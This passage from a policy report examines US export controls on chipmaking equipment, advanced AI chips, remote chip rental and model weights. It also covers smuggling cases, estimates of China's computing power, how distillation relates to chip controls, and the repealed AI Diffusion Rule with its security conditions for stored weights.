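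The delay between the agreement and the rules gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy machines before the restrictions took effect. ASML had expected its 2023 sales to China to be flat, but they more than doubled to about €7 billion, partly because of this rush to buy and partly because ASML was filling old orders.

### Servicing and older machines

In October 2023, the United States began requiring US licences for some exports of two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch took over that licensing in September 2024. Their trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted "for our safety", according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). Domino Theory's explanation is that Washington was reportedly threatening to use the foreign direct product rule to make the Dutch regulate servicing, and that doing the licensing themselves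 gave the Dutch more control over what ASML could ship.

These machines need spare parts, software and skilled engineers for as long as they run, so a government that controls servicing has some power over machines sold years earlier. In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that China had bought before the Dutch controls (Fortune, 2024).

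The two governments reached a partial compromise. In December 2024, BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. A partner could thus avoid the American rule by adopting controls that the United States found acceptable. The Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment to their controls in April 2025.

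In April 2026, some members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of all immersion DUV machines and further restrict servicing (van Gerven, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, 2026). That month, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked Secretary of State Rubio to press the Dutch again (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington in July. According to Bits&Chips, he said his country shared the American concern about sensitive technology.

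The bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), and in late November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it".

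Supporters of the bill had by then attached it to the annual defense bill, which made it more likely to pass. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that the bill might be delayed until 2027. The threat of unilateral controls may still produce a compromise, as it seems to have done in 2024. But the Dutch were able to present their earlier restrictions as their own security policy, which is much harder to do when Congress sets a public deadline.

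### Do the same conditions hold for AI models?

Four conditions help explain these results, and AI models meet them poorly. The conditions are few suppliers, a product officials can see, a credible export control behind the request, and a substitute the buyer can use.

The Netherlands could stop every sale of EUV machines to China because no other country had a supplier. No partner government has similar power over Chinese AI models. Companies in any country can host Kimi K3, so if a government persuaded one cloud provider to drop it, that provider's customers would mostly switch to another. The leading American models do come from a few suppliers, but Washington can regulate those at home.

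An AI model is much harder to spot than a chipmaking machine or telecoms equipment. An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tons, and a mobile operator knows what equipment it has installed on its masts. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models in 2026, points out that a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee found much of this use hard to track even in the United States. If a foreign government agreed to remove such models, Washington would struggle to check that it had. Control over servicing would not help either, because downloaded weights don't need servicing.

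Washington has part of a credible control, since it can withhold chips from a partner or a Chinese lab. But the 2020 rule changed Britain's decision because it made Huawei's future equipment less trustworthy, whereas a new chip rule would not make K3 any worse for a ministry that already had the weights.

Britain could also turn to Nokia and Ericsson, though this left it with two 5G suppliers instead of three. For open-weight models, the House committee concluded that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the price and performance customers want. Washington has the best chance of changing this condition, because American labs could release better open-weight models and the government could help pay for them. Switching would also be easier than with 5G. The committee warns that replacing an embedded model can take months, whereas Britain gave its operators more than seven years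 to remove Huawei.

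## Controlling exports of advanced chips

The 2020 rule against Huawei worked because foreign chip factories depended on American technology. Washington uses the same dependence against Chinese AI labs. Companies need a license to sell China any chip above certain performance limits, and since 2022 BIS has repeatedly revised the limits, the countries covered and the chances of getting a license. Chinese companies have still obtained restricted chips by smuggling them or by renting them abroad, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026.

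### How a chip becomes controlled

BIS scores a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (how many binary digits each number takes up). For Nvidia's H100 and the weaker H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the scores are:

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

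H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needs a US license for export to China. Nvidia's H100 scores more than three times that threshold, and its H20 scores about half.

Multiplying by bit length keeps the score about the same whichever precision a maker quotes. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score. Only "dense" operations count. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which assume the chip can skip some calculations involving zeros.

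A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer wire together many small chips, each just under the limit. BIS therefore also limits performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a license if its density reaches 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license if its density reaches 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. Nvidia almost certainly designed it to fall short of both thresholds, which it does by about 30 points of TPP for the first and 0.3 of density for the second.

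TPP does not take memory into account. Training depends heavily on raw calculation, but answering users' questions often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch the model's weights from memory. The H20 does that faster than the H100, so Nvidia's weakened chip was poor for training but good for serving users. When BIS relaxed its policy on some stronger chips in January 2026, it set limits on both measures. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives them as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The manufacturers' published figures show which chips qualify:

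| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, barely |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

### Rules and reversals, 2022 to early 2026

BIS introduced the 4,800 limit in October 2022, but at first it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which was much like the H100 but had a slower connection. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, added the density test and extended the license requirement to dozens more countries, including Kazakhstan. Nvidia then brought out the H20. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for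 Advanced Computing* (December 2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which made it harder for Huawei to build its own chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by requiring licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorting countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Closest allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits on purchases |
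| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | A national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, with more for approved data center operators |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 50,000 H100s (790 million ÷ 15,800). Small orders did not count toward it. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that companies based in top-tier countries could apply for a single authorization to build data centers anywhere except arms-embargoed countries. Companies from other eligible countries could apply for an authorization that covered one country.

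The caps would have made it harder to smuggle large numbers of chips through any one country, because the chips would have had to fit within its quota. But the caps would also have restricted many honest buyers, and governments in the middle tier protested. Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Commerce Department abandoned the rule two days before the deadline.

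In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would now need a license to sell the H20 to China. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

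On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP, and that the government would get 25 percent. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the administration put this into effect on January 15 through the change in BIS's license review and a tariff on chips entering the United States for required testing. The testing requirement allows the United States to impose a tariff on chips made in Taiwan that are bound for China.

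BIS also requires that an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.

Far fewer H200 chips reached China than critics expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, just over 1 percent of that number. Nvidia has since said that it is no longer shipping H200s to China.

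### What the November 2026 rule does

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could usually rent one abroad and use it remotely. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

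The new rule requires a license for chips going into a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It does not declare rented computing time to be an export. The license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as a restriction on data centers located in those countries. A data center in Norway, for example, would need a license to use new Nvidia chips to provide that much computing power to Alibaba.

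A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. In terms of H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or about 330 of the newer B200s. The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share their work as a unified whole. An operator might therefore try to stay below it by running its sites separately, and Morrison Foerster expects the industry to question how BIS adds them up.

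BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they risk losing access to future chips. BIS also made claims about the legality of some earlier rental arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

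The rule also covers chips that foreign companies design and have made elsewhere. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has now reduced the ways to show this when the designer comes from certain countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made in Taiwan by passing it off as something less powerful.

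The new license requirement for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil addresses chip smuggling, not chip rental. BIS has replaced the Diffusion Rule's caps on most of the world with license requirements for these five countries, in addition to those it already covered by 2023.

BIS issued these measures as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. It acted at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to Wiley. The timing was partly due to a scandal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang has since returned. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also complained that Commerce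 was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

Chinese companies reacted at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule left everyone in China with less advanced computing power and would probably delay Tencent's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that it could affect some data center plans abroad. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Jordan Nanos, Dylan Patel and Simi Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. The firm tracks $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return once BIS starts granting licenses.

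The rule leaves a large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still build a data center in the United States and use it from China, because the chips never leave the country. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate has not passed it.

### Smuggled and rented chips

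Megaspeed is the best-documented case, and it involves both renting and suspected smuggling. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Grunewald estimates that China received less than a third as many H200s under license. Megaspeed rented many of its chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. This was generally legal at the time, provided that neither Megaspeed nor an ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Whether Megaspeed met that condition was unclear, since Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

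The evidence of smuggling is weaker. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips in other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through it to Malaysia.

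Some of the other alleged cases are as large. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In that case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Grunewald also cites a press report, based on two people's accounts, that a network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of these may be chips that Megaspeed bought.

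Grunewald notes that in most of these cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any obvious use for and gets them anyway. A seller could catch many such buyers by asking where the servers will be installed and how they will be powered. The OBON order would have failed that test for lack of electricity alone.

Trade statistics suggest that smuggling goes well beyond the known cases. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the next country it goes to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. But this also means a great many Taiwanese servers are reaching China indirectly. Those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000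 each, a price that makes sense only for AI servers.

These imports could include H200s sold under license. If 40,000 of them came in servers of eight, at $400,000 a server, they would account for

40,000 ÷ 8 × $400,000 = $2 billion.

Nanos and colleagues estimate at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026, so licensed sales would explain only a small part. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. Their firm sells its data to investors and does not publish all of it, so outsiders cannot fully check that total. They also believe that the largest source is the United States, through reexports. If so, the new license requirements for five other countries will miss most of the problem.

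Foreign subsidiaries gave Chinese companies another route to advanced chips. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to sell these chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located (Quartz, 2026). But after Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule, confusion about which rules were in force may have led exporters to sell to such subsidiaries in places like Malaysia without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement still applied. According to Arise News' *US Moves to Block Chinese Firms from Accessing Advanced Nvidia Chips*, one industry source thought hundreds of thousands of chips might have shipped in the meantime, though nobody has confirmed that number.

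According to Just Security, some Chinese labs have carried training data to data centers in Southeast Asia, trained models there, and presumably brought the weights home. Chip export controls cannot stop labs from carrying hard drives abroad, but the new rule can make it harder for them to find a data center to use.

#### The BIS inquiry

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a BIS spokesperson told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. BIS has not published any findings. In November, Chinese financing documents indicated that Moonshot was renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. A senior US official said in February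 that the government believed DeepSeek had also used banned chips, training its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200.

Inquiries into unlicensed chip exports give the government a simpler case against a lab than distillation does. Exporting the chips without a license is already an offense, so the government does not have to settle whether a model's answers are property or how much they helped the lab. But it does have to identify the chips and the people who moved them, and a lab that only rented the chips may have broken no rule.

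### How much computing power China has

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of its advanced chips, and the published estimates measure different things. The Federal Reserve's shares, 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, cover the high-end capacity each country already had. The gap in new production is much wider. In a piece on the Hudson Institute's website, David Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for its estimates of 2026 production. Measured in Nvidia B300 equivalents, they are about 6.89 million chips for American companies and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or about 1 to 2 percent of the American total.

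China's share of installed capacity is higher partly because its companies bought large numbers of American chips before the rules tightened, and partly because they still get some. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. In October, before the new rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that the chips Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centers would alone supply about a third by the end of 2027. If these estimates are roughly right, better enforcement would matter much more than another adjustment to the 4,800 limit.

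Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts of power and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and mentions an unconfirmed report that it could grow to as many as 50 buildings.

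The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.3 for an actual H100 in an Nvidia server. China has plenty of electricity to cover the difference, but its shortage of chips is harder to overcome. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output at first. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026, a gap that should shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then each Nvidia chip will be so much more powerful that Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory.

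These comparisons depend on the unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that an H100-equivalent is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. This measure leaves out memory, which matters for serving users. It also leaves out software, and Nvidia's software is better established. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

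### Does distillation undercut chip controls?

Chip controls are meant to keep China's computing power well below America's. Distillation lets a Chinese lab benefit from American computing power without having the chips. An American company has already used a great deal of computing to work out how to make its model good at, say, debugging code, and a lab that trains on the model's answers gets some of the benefit. Just Security calls distillation a software adaptation to hardware limits, the latest in a series of adaptations that includes stockpiling, smuggling and front companies. On this view, tighter chip controls will lead to more copying, because a lab that can run fewer experiments of its own gains more from other labs' results.

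Chip scarcity is a plausible reason for labs to distill American models, but it is not the only one. The models' answers are cheap, and a lab with unlimited chips would probably still want them. Ending the chip controls would therefore be a poor way to stop the copying.

The opposite argument is that a lab needs chips to make much use of what it copies. DeepSeek's own figures show how far this is true. It reported the following computing time on H800s:

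| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| V3, complete training | 2,788,000 |
| V3, training after pretraining only | 5,000 |
| R1, additional training on top of V3 | 147,000 |

The middle row is the stage at which a lab would normally train on another model's answers. (DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 models there.) It took less than 0.2 percent of the total. A data center with 760 H100s, just within the new limit on renting to Chinese companies, could do that much work in

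5,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 7 hours.

It could complete all of V3's training in about five months. The November rule therefore does little to stop a lab from fine-tuning a model on copied answers.

Chip controls have much more effect on the model that receives the answers. A lab still has to pretrain it, and buying enough answers to replace ordinary pretraining data would be absurdly expensive. At $15 per million tokens, enough text from Claude to replace V3's 14.8 trillion would have cost

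14.8 million × $15 = $222 million,

or about 40 times what DeepSeek reported spending on V3's final training run. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing, because the lab's own model has to make huge numbers of attempts at each kind of task. R1 needed almost 30 times as many chip-hours as V3's fine-tuning, and labs have since expanded this stage considerably. Borrowed answers can provide a better starting point, and a borrowed judge can grade the attempts, but neither can make the attempts for the lab.

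Serving users takes chips as well. As a rule of thumb, training a model requires about six operations per active parameter for each token, and running it requires about two. DeepSeek would therefore have used as much computing on serving V3 as on pretraining it after handling

14.8 trillion × 6 ÷ 2 ≈ 44 trillion tokens.

A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in about six weeks, and sooner in practice, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating answers than when training. A lab can reduce the computing needed by distilling a skill into a smaller model, which AsiaOne describes as a large part of the attraction for Chinese industry. But the smaller model loses some of the original's ability, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen did.

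Distillation reduces the research and experiments a lab must do, while chip controls limit how large a model it can train, how much reinforcement learning it can do and how many customers it can serve. A lab with few chips can use answers copied from a frontier model to stay closer to the frontier than it otherwise would. The same answers would be more useful to a lab with many chips, which could train a larger model on them and improve it further. In a paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic therefore recommends that the US government tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation together. Anthropic would gain commercially from both, but its reasoning is sound.

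Chip controls do less to stop a copied skill from spreading. If the lab publishes its weights, a cloud company in Frankfurt can run them on legally bought Nvidia chips and serve customers the lab could not.

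## Controlling exports of model weights

Chip controls limit what a Chinese lab can train, but a lab that obtained the weights of an American model would need only enough chips to run it. BIS has written one general rule on exporting weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026, but anyone drafting a replacement would face the same choices about which models to cover and who may hold them.

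### Which models needed a license

BIS gave the weights of the most advanced models their own code on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out, but are useless without trained weights. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

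BIS defined "most advanced" by the amount of computing used to train a model, because exporters needed a definition they could check. Code 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations.

BIS counted them with the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four work out how to correct the parameter. For a model with a trillion active parameters (those it uses on each token), the threshold comes at about 17 trillion tokens:

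6 × 1 trillion × 16.7 trillion ≈ 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 percent of the threshold.

Exporters had to count the operations used in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The rule also accounted for distillation, so an American company could not escape it by exporting a smaller model distilled from its flagship. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it as well.

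The rule could in principle also have covered a Chinese copy of Claude, but the campaigns that Anthropic described in February were probably too small. Ten percent of V3's training data is about 1.5 trillion tokens, at least 18 times the 16 to 80 billion that the three accused labs plausibly collected in total. A lab could also avoid the rule by publishing its weights, as most of the accused labs do.

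### How open models moved the line

BIS did not control published weights, however much computing went into them. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Export law has long exempted published information, but applying that exemption to weights had an odd result. A company would have needed a license to send its weights to one bank in Singapore but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them.

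BIS also exempted some closed models, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal one that was worse than a free alternative. It described these as closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The legal text, however, measured the exemption in training operations. A closed model was exempt if it had taken fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. Some invented cases show how this worked:

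| Operations used to train the closed model | Operations needed to match the best open model | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | Any number | No, because it is below the threshold |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No, because the open model has raised the line |

An open model therefore raised the threshold only if training it took enough computation. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token as V3 does, about 5.5 percent, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Even twice that would fall short of the threshold, so a model as strong as K3 might not have freed any weaker American models from the rule.

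The threshold would also have become outdated as models grew and training methods improved. BIS noted that developers were increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a model exactly at the threshold in January 2025 would have used only a sixteenth as much computing as the largest models two years later. The rule would then cover many models that are no longer exceptional. Better methods also let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so models below the threshold can have dangerous abilities. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available and promised to consider them. Testing what a model can do would be more accurate than counting operations, but a company can count operations before it finishes training, while tests may reveal a dangerous ability only after the weights have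 left the country.

### Who could hold the weights abroad

Exporters would have needed a license to send covered weights to any country, even Canada. BIS made a large exception for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies in the top tier of its chip rules. These companies could have received weights without a license anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China, if they met certain security conditions. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to license applications for companies headquartered anywhere else. Microsoft could therefore have put a covered model in its own data center in India, while an Indian company would almost certainly have been unable to get one.

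The rule would have restricted American developers less than it appears. They need copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers quickly, but they usually keep those copies with American cloud companies, which qualified for the exception. The rule would mainly have hurt companies such as the UAE's G42 that wanted to hold a closed American model themselves.

BIS used a new version of the foreign direct product rule to extend the controls to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. If Moonshot had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to a customer in Dubai. BIS had little chance of detecting such a transfer, since the weights would not pass through customs. It could have threatened a French company's future chip supplies, but it had less leverage over Chinese labs, which were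 already cut off from the best chips.

BIS also assumed that nobody could train a model this large without advanced chips made with American technology, but that assumption is weakening. If the chips at Huawei's Horinger site ran at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may fall under American rules too, because their production probably depends on American technology, but a Chinese lab using them has little reason to apply for a license.

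#### The security conditions

The security conditions for storing weights abroad were probably the most useful part of the rule. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, sets them out in unusual detail. A data center had to meet standards similar to those for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to check it every year. Its core rooms could have no windows, and it needed either constant patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to keep weights on machines that no other organization used and refuse unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government, its military or a company on the Entity List.

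One condition took advantage of the size of the file. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that led to the weights. If a thief could have extracted the weights within six months at the permitted speed, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the cutoff would be

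1 trillion ÷ 15.8 million ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A slow home internet connection is faster than that. Any busy commercial service would exceed that rate just by sending customers their answers, so in practice the operator would have to make sure the connection could carry only answers.

BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet these conditions. By then it had been ignoring the whole rule for eight months.

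### Eighteen months on paper

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It said in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. The PDF was more accurate, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. Commerce later told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a formal repeal.

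Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce should have submitted its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses before it can take effect, and Congress then has a limited time to reject it through a special procedure. Commerce argued that the announcement only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed on May 12, 2026. An agency may decide which violations to pursue first, but Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone, which removed the license requirements in practice. GAO therefore concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit. The planned repeal was a separate matter and not yet ready for review.

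The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the rule remained legally in force and the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company that had sent covered weights to an Indian customer could in theory face charges under a later administration. The company would have a good defense, since Commerce had publicly said it would not enforce the requirement, but a cautious general counsel might still have refused to approve the transfer.

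Congress did little in response to the decision. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. A measure to reject the announcement would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so it had almost no chance of succeeding.

BIS sent the White House a final rule on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier notice of BIS's plans described the rule as repealing parts of the Diffusion Rule and replacing them with something simpler. In August, the online Code of Federal Regulations still contained the exception for weights, as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows.

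The formal repeal came on November 19, in the rule on remote access to chips. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) treats the repeal mainly as good news for Nvidia and the big American cloud companies. BIS (2026) discussed chips and servers in its announcement but did not mention weights. Unpublished American weights still fall under the EAR's general provisions. BIS can require a license if, for example, the recipient is on the Entity List, but the amount of computing used to train a model no longer triggers one.

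### What a license cannot prevent

A license requirement is useful for controlling lawful transfers of model weights, but it does not stop thieves. The government gains little by forbidding transfers to Chinese competitors, because the owner of a frontier model already has strong commercial reasons not to make them. It gains more by controlling transfers to customers and partners, who may guard the weights less carefully than the owner does.

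The best-known leaks of weights came through people whom the developer had trusted with a copy. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer leaked an older model from the French company Mistral. Neither was a frontier model. BIS could have made such leaks less likely by limiting who may hold a copy and how they store it.

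There is little public evidence of attempts to steal frontier weights. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. A former Google engineer, indicted in 2024 and convicted by a jury in January 2026, had copied files about chips and data centers, not weights. This is not very reassuring, because a spy agency that stole weights would keep quiet and the company might never notice.

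The Diffusion Rule would have done little against an insider. Export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS waived this for regular employees of American and allied companies. The waiver was reasonable, since the leading labs employ many foreign researchers, but it left the labs to decide whom to trust. The rule would have been more useful for prosecuting a theft. An export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with 15 for economic espionage, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that the weights were a trade secret.

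BIS's security conditions also had a large gap, because they applied only to copies stored abroad. The companies develop their models and keep many of their copies in the United States, and a thief would target whichever copy was easiest to steal.

In the United States, security has depended largely on the companies themselves. The best-known standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable governments' highest-priority operations. They thought companies could not yet reach the top level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it added limits on outgoing data much like those in BIS's rule, but it did not claim it could stop a state-sponsored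 program that specifically targeted the company.

The US government would therefore protect weights better by helping American labs defend them than by reviving the license requirement alone. A sensible rule could combine the two, with the same security conditions for every copy of a covered model, whether it is stored in the United States or abroad. BIS would probably need another agency or a new law to apply those conditions domestically, because its authority is mainly over exports.

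Neither half would affect distillation, because BIS put no new restrictions on using models through apps or APIs. It wanted foreign customers to benefit from American models while the weights stayed secure.

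## Controlling access to models run in the cloud

A lab can distill Claude by collecting its answers through user accounts, without access to its weights. Anthropic can refuse an account to anyone, but it is much less clear whether the US government can use export law to make an American company refuse foreign users. The Commerce Department has tried this once, in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to copying. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

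### What the companies do

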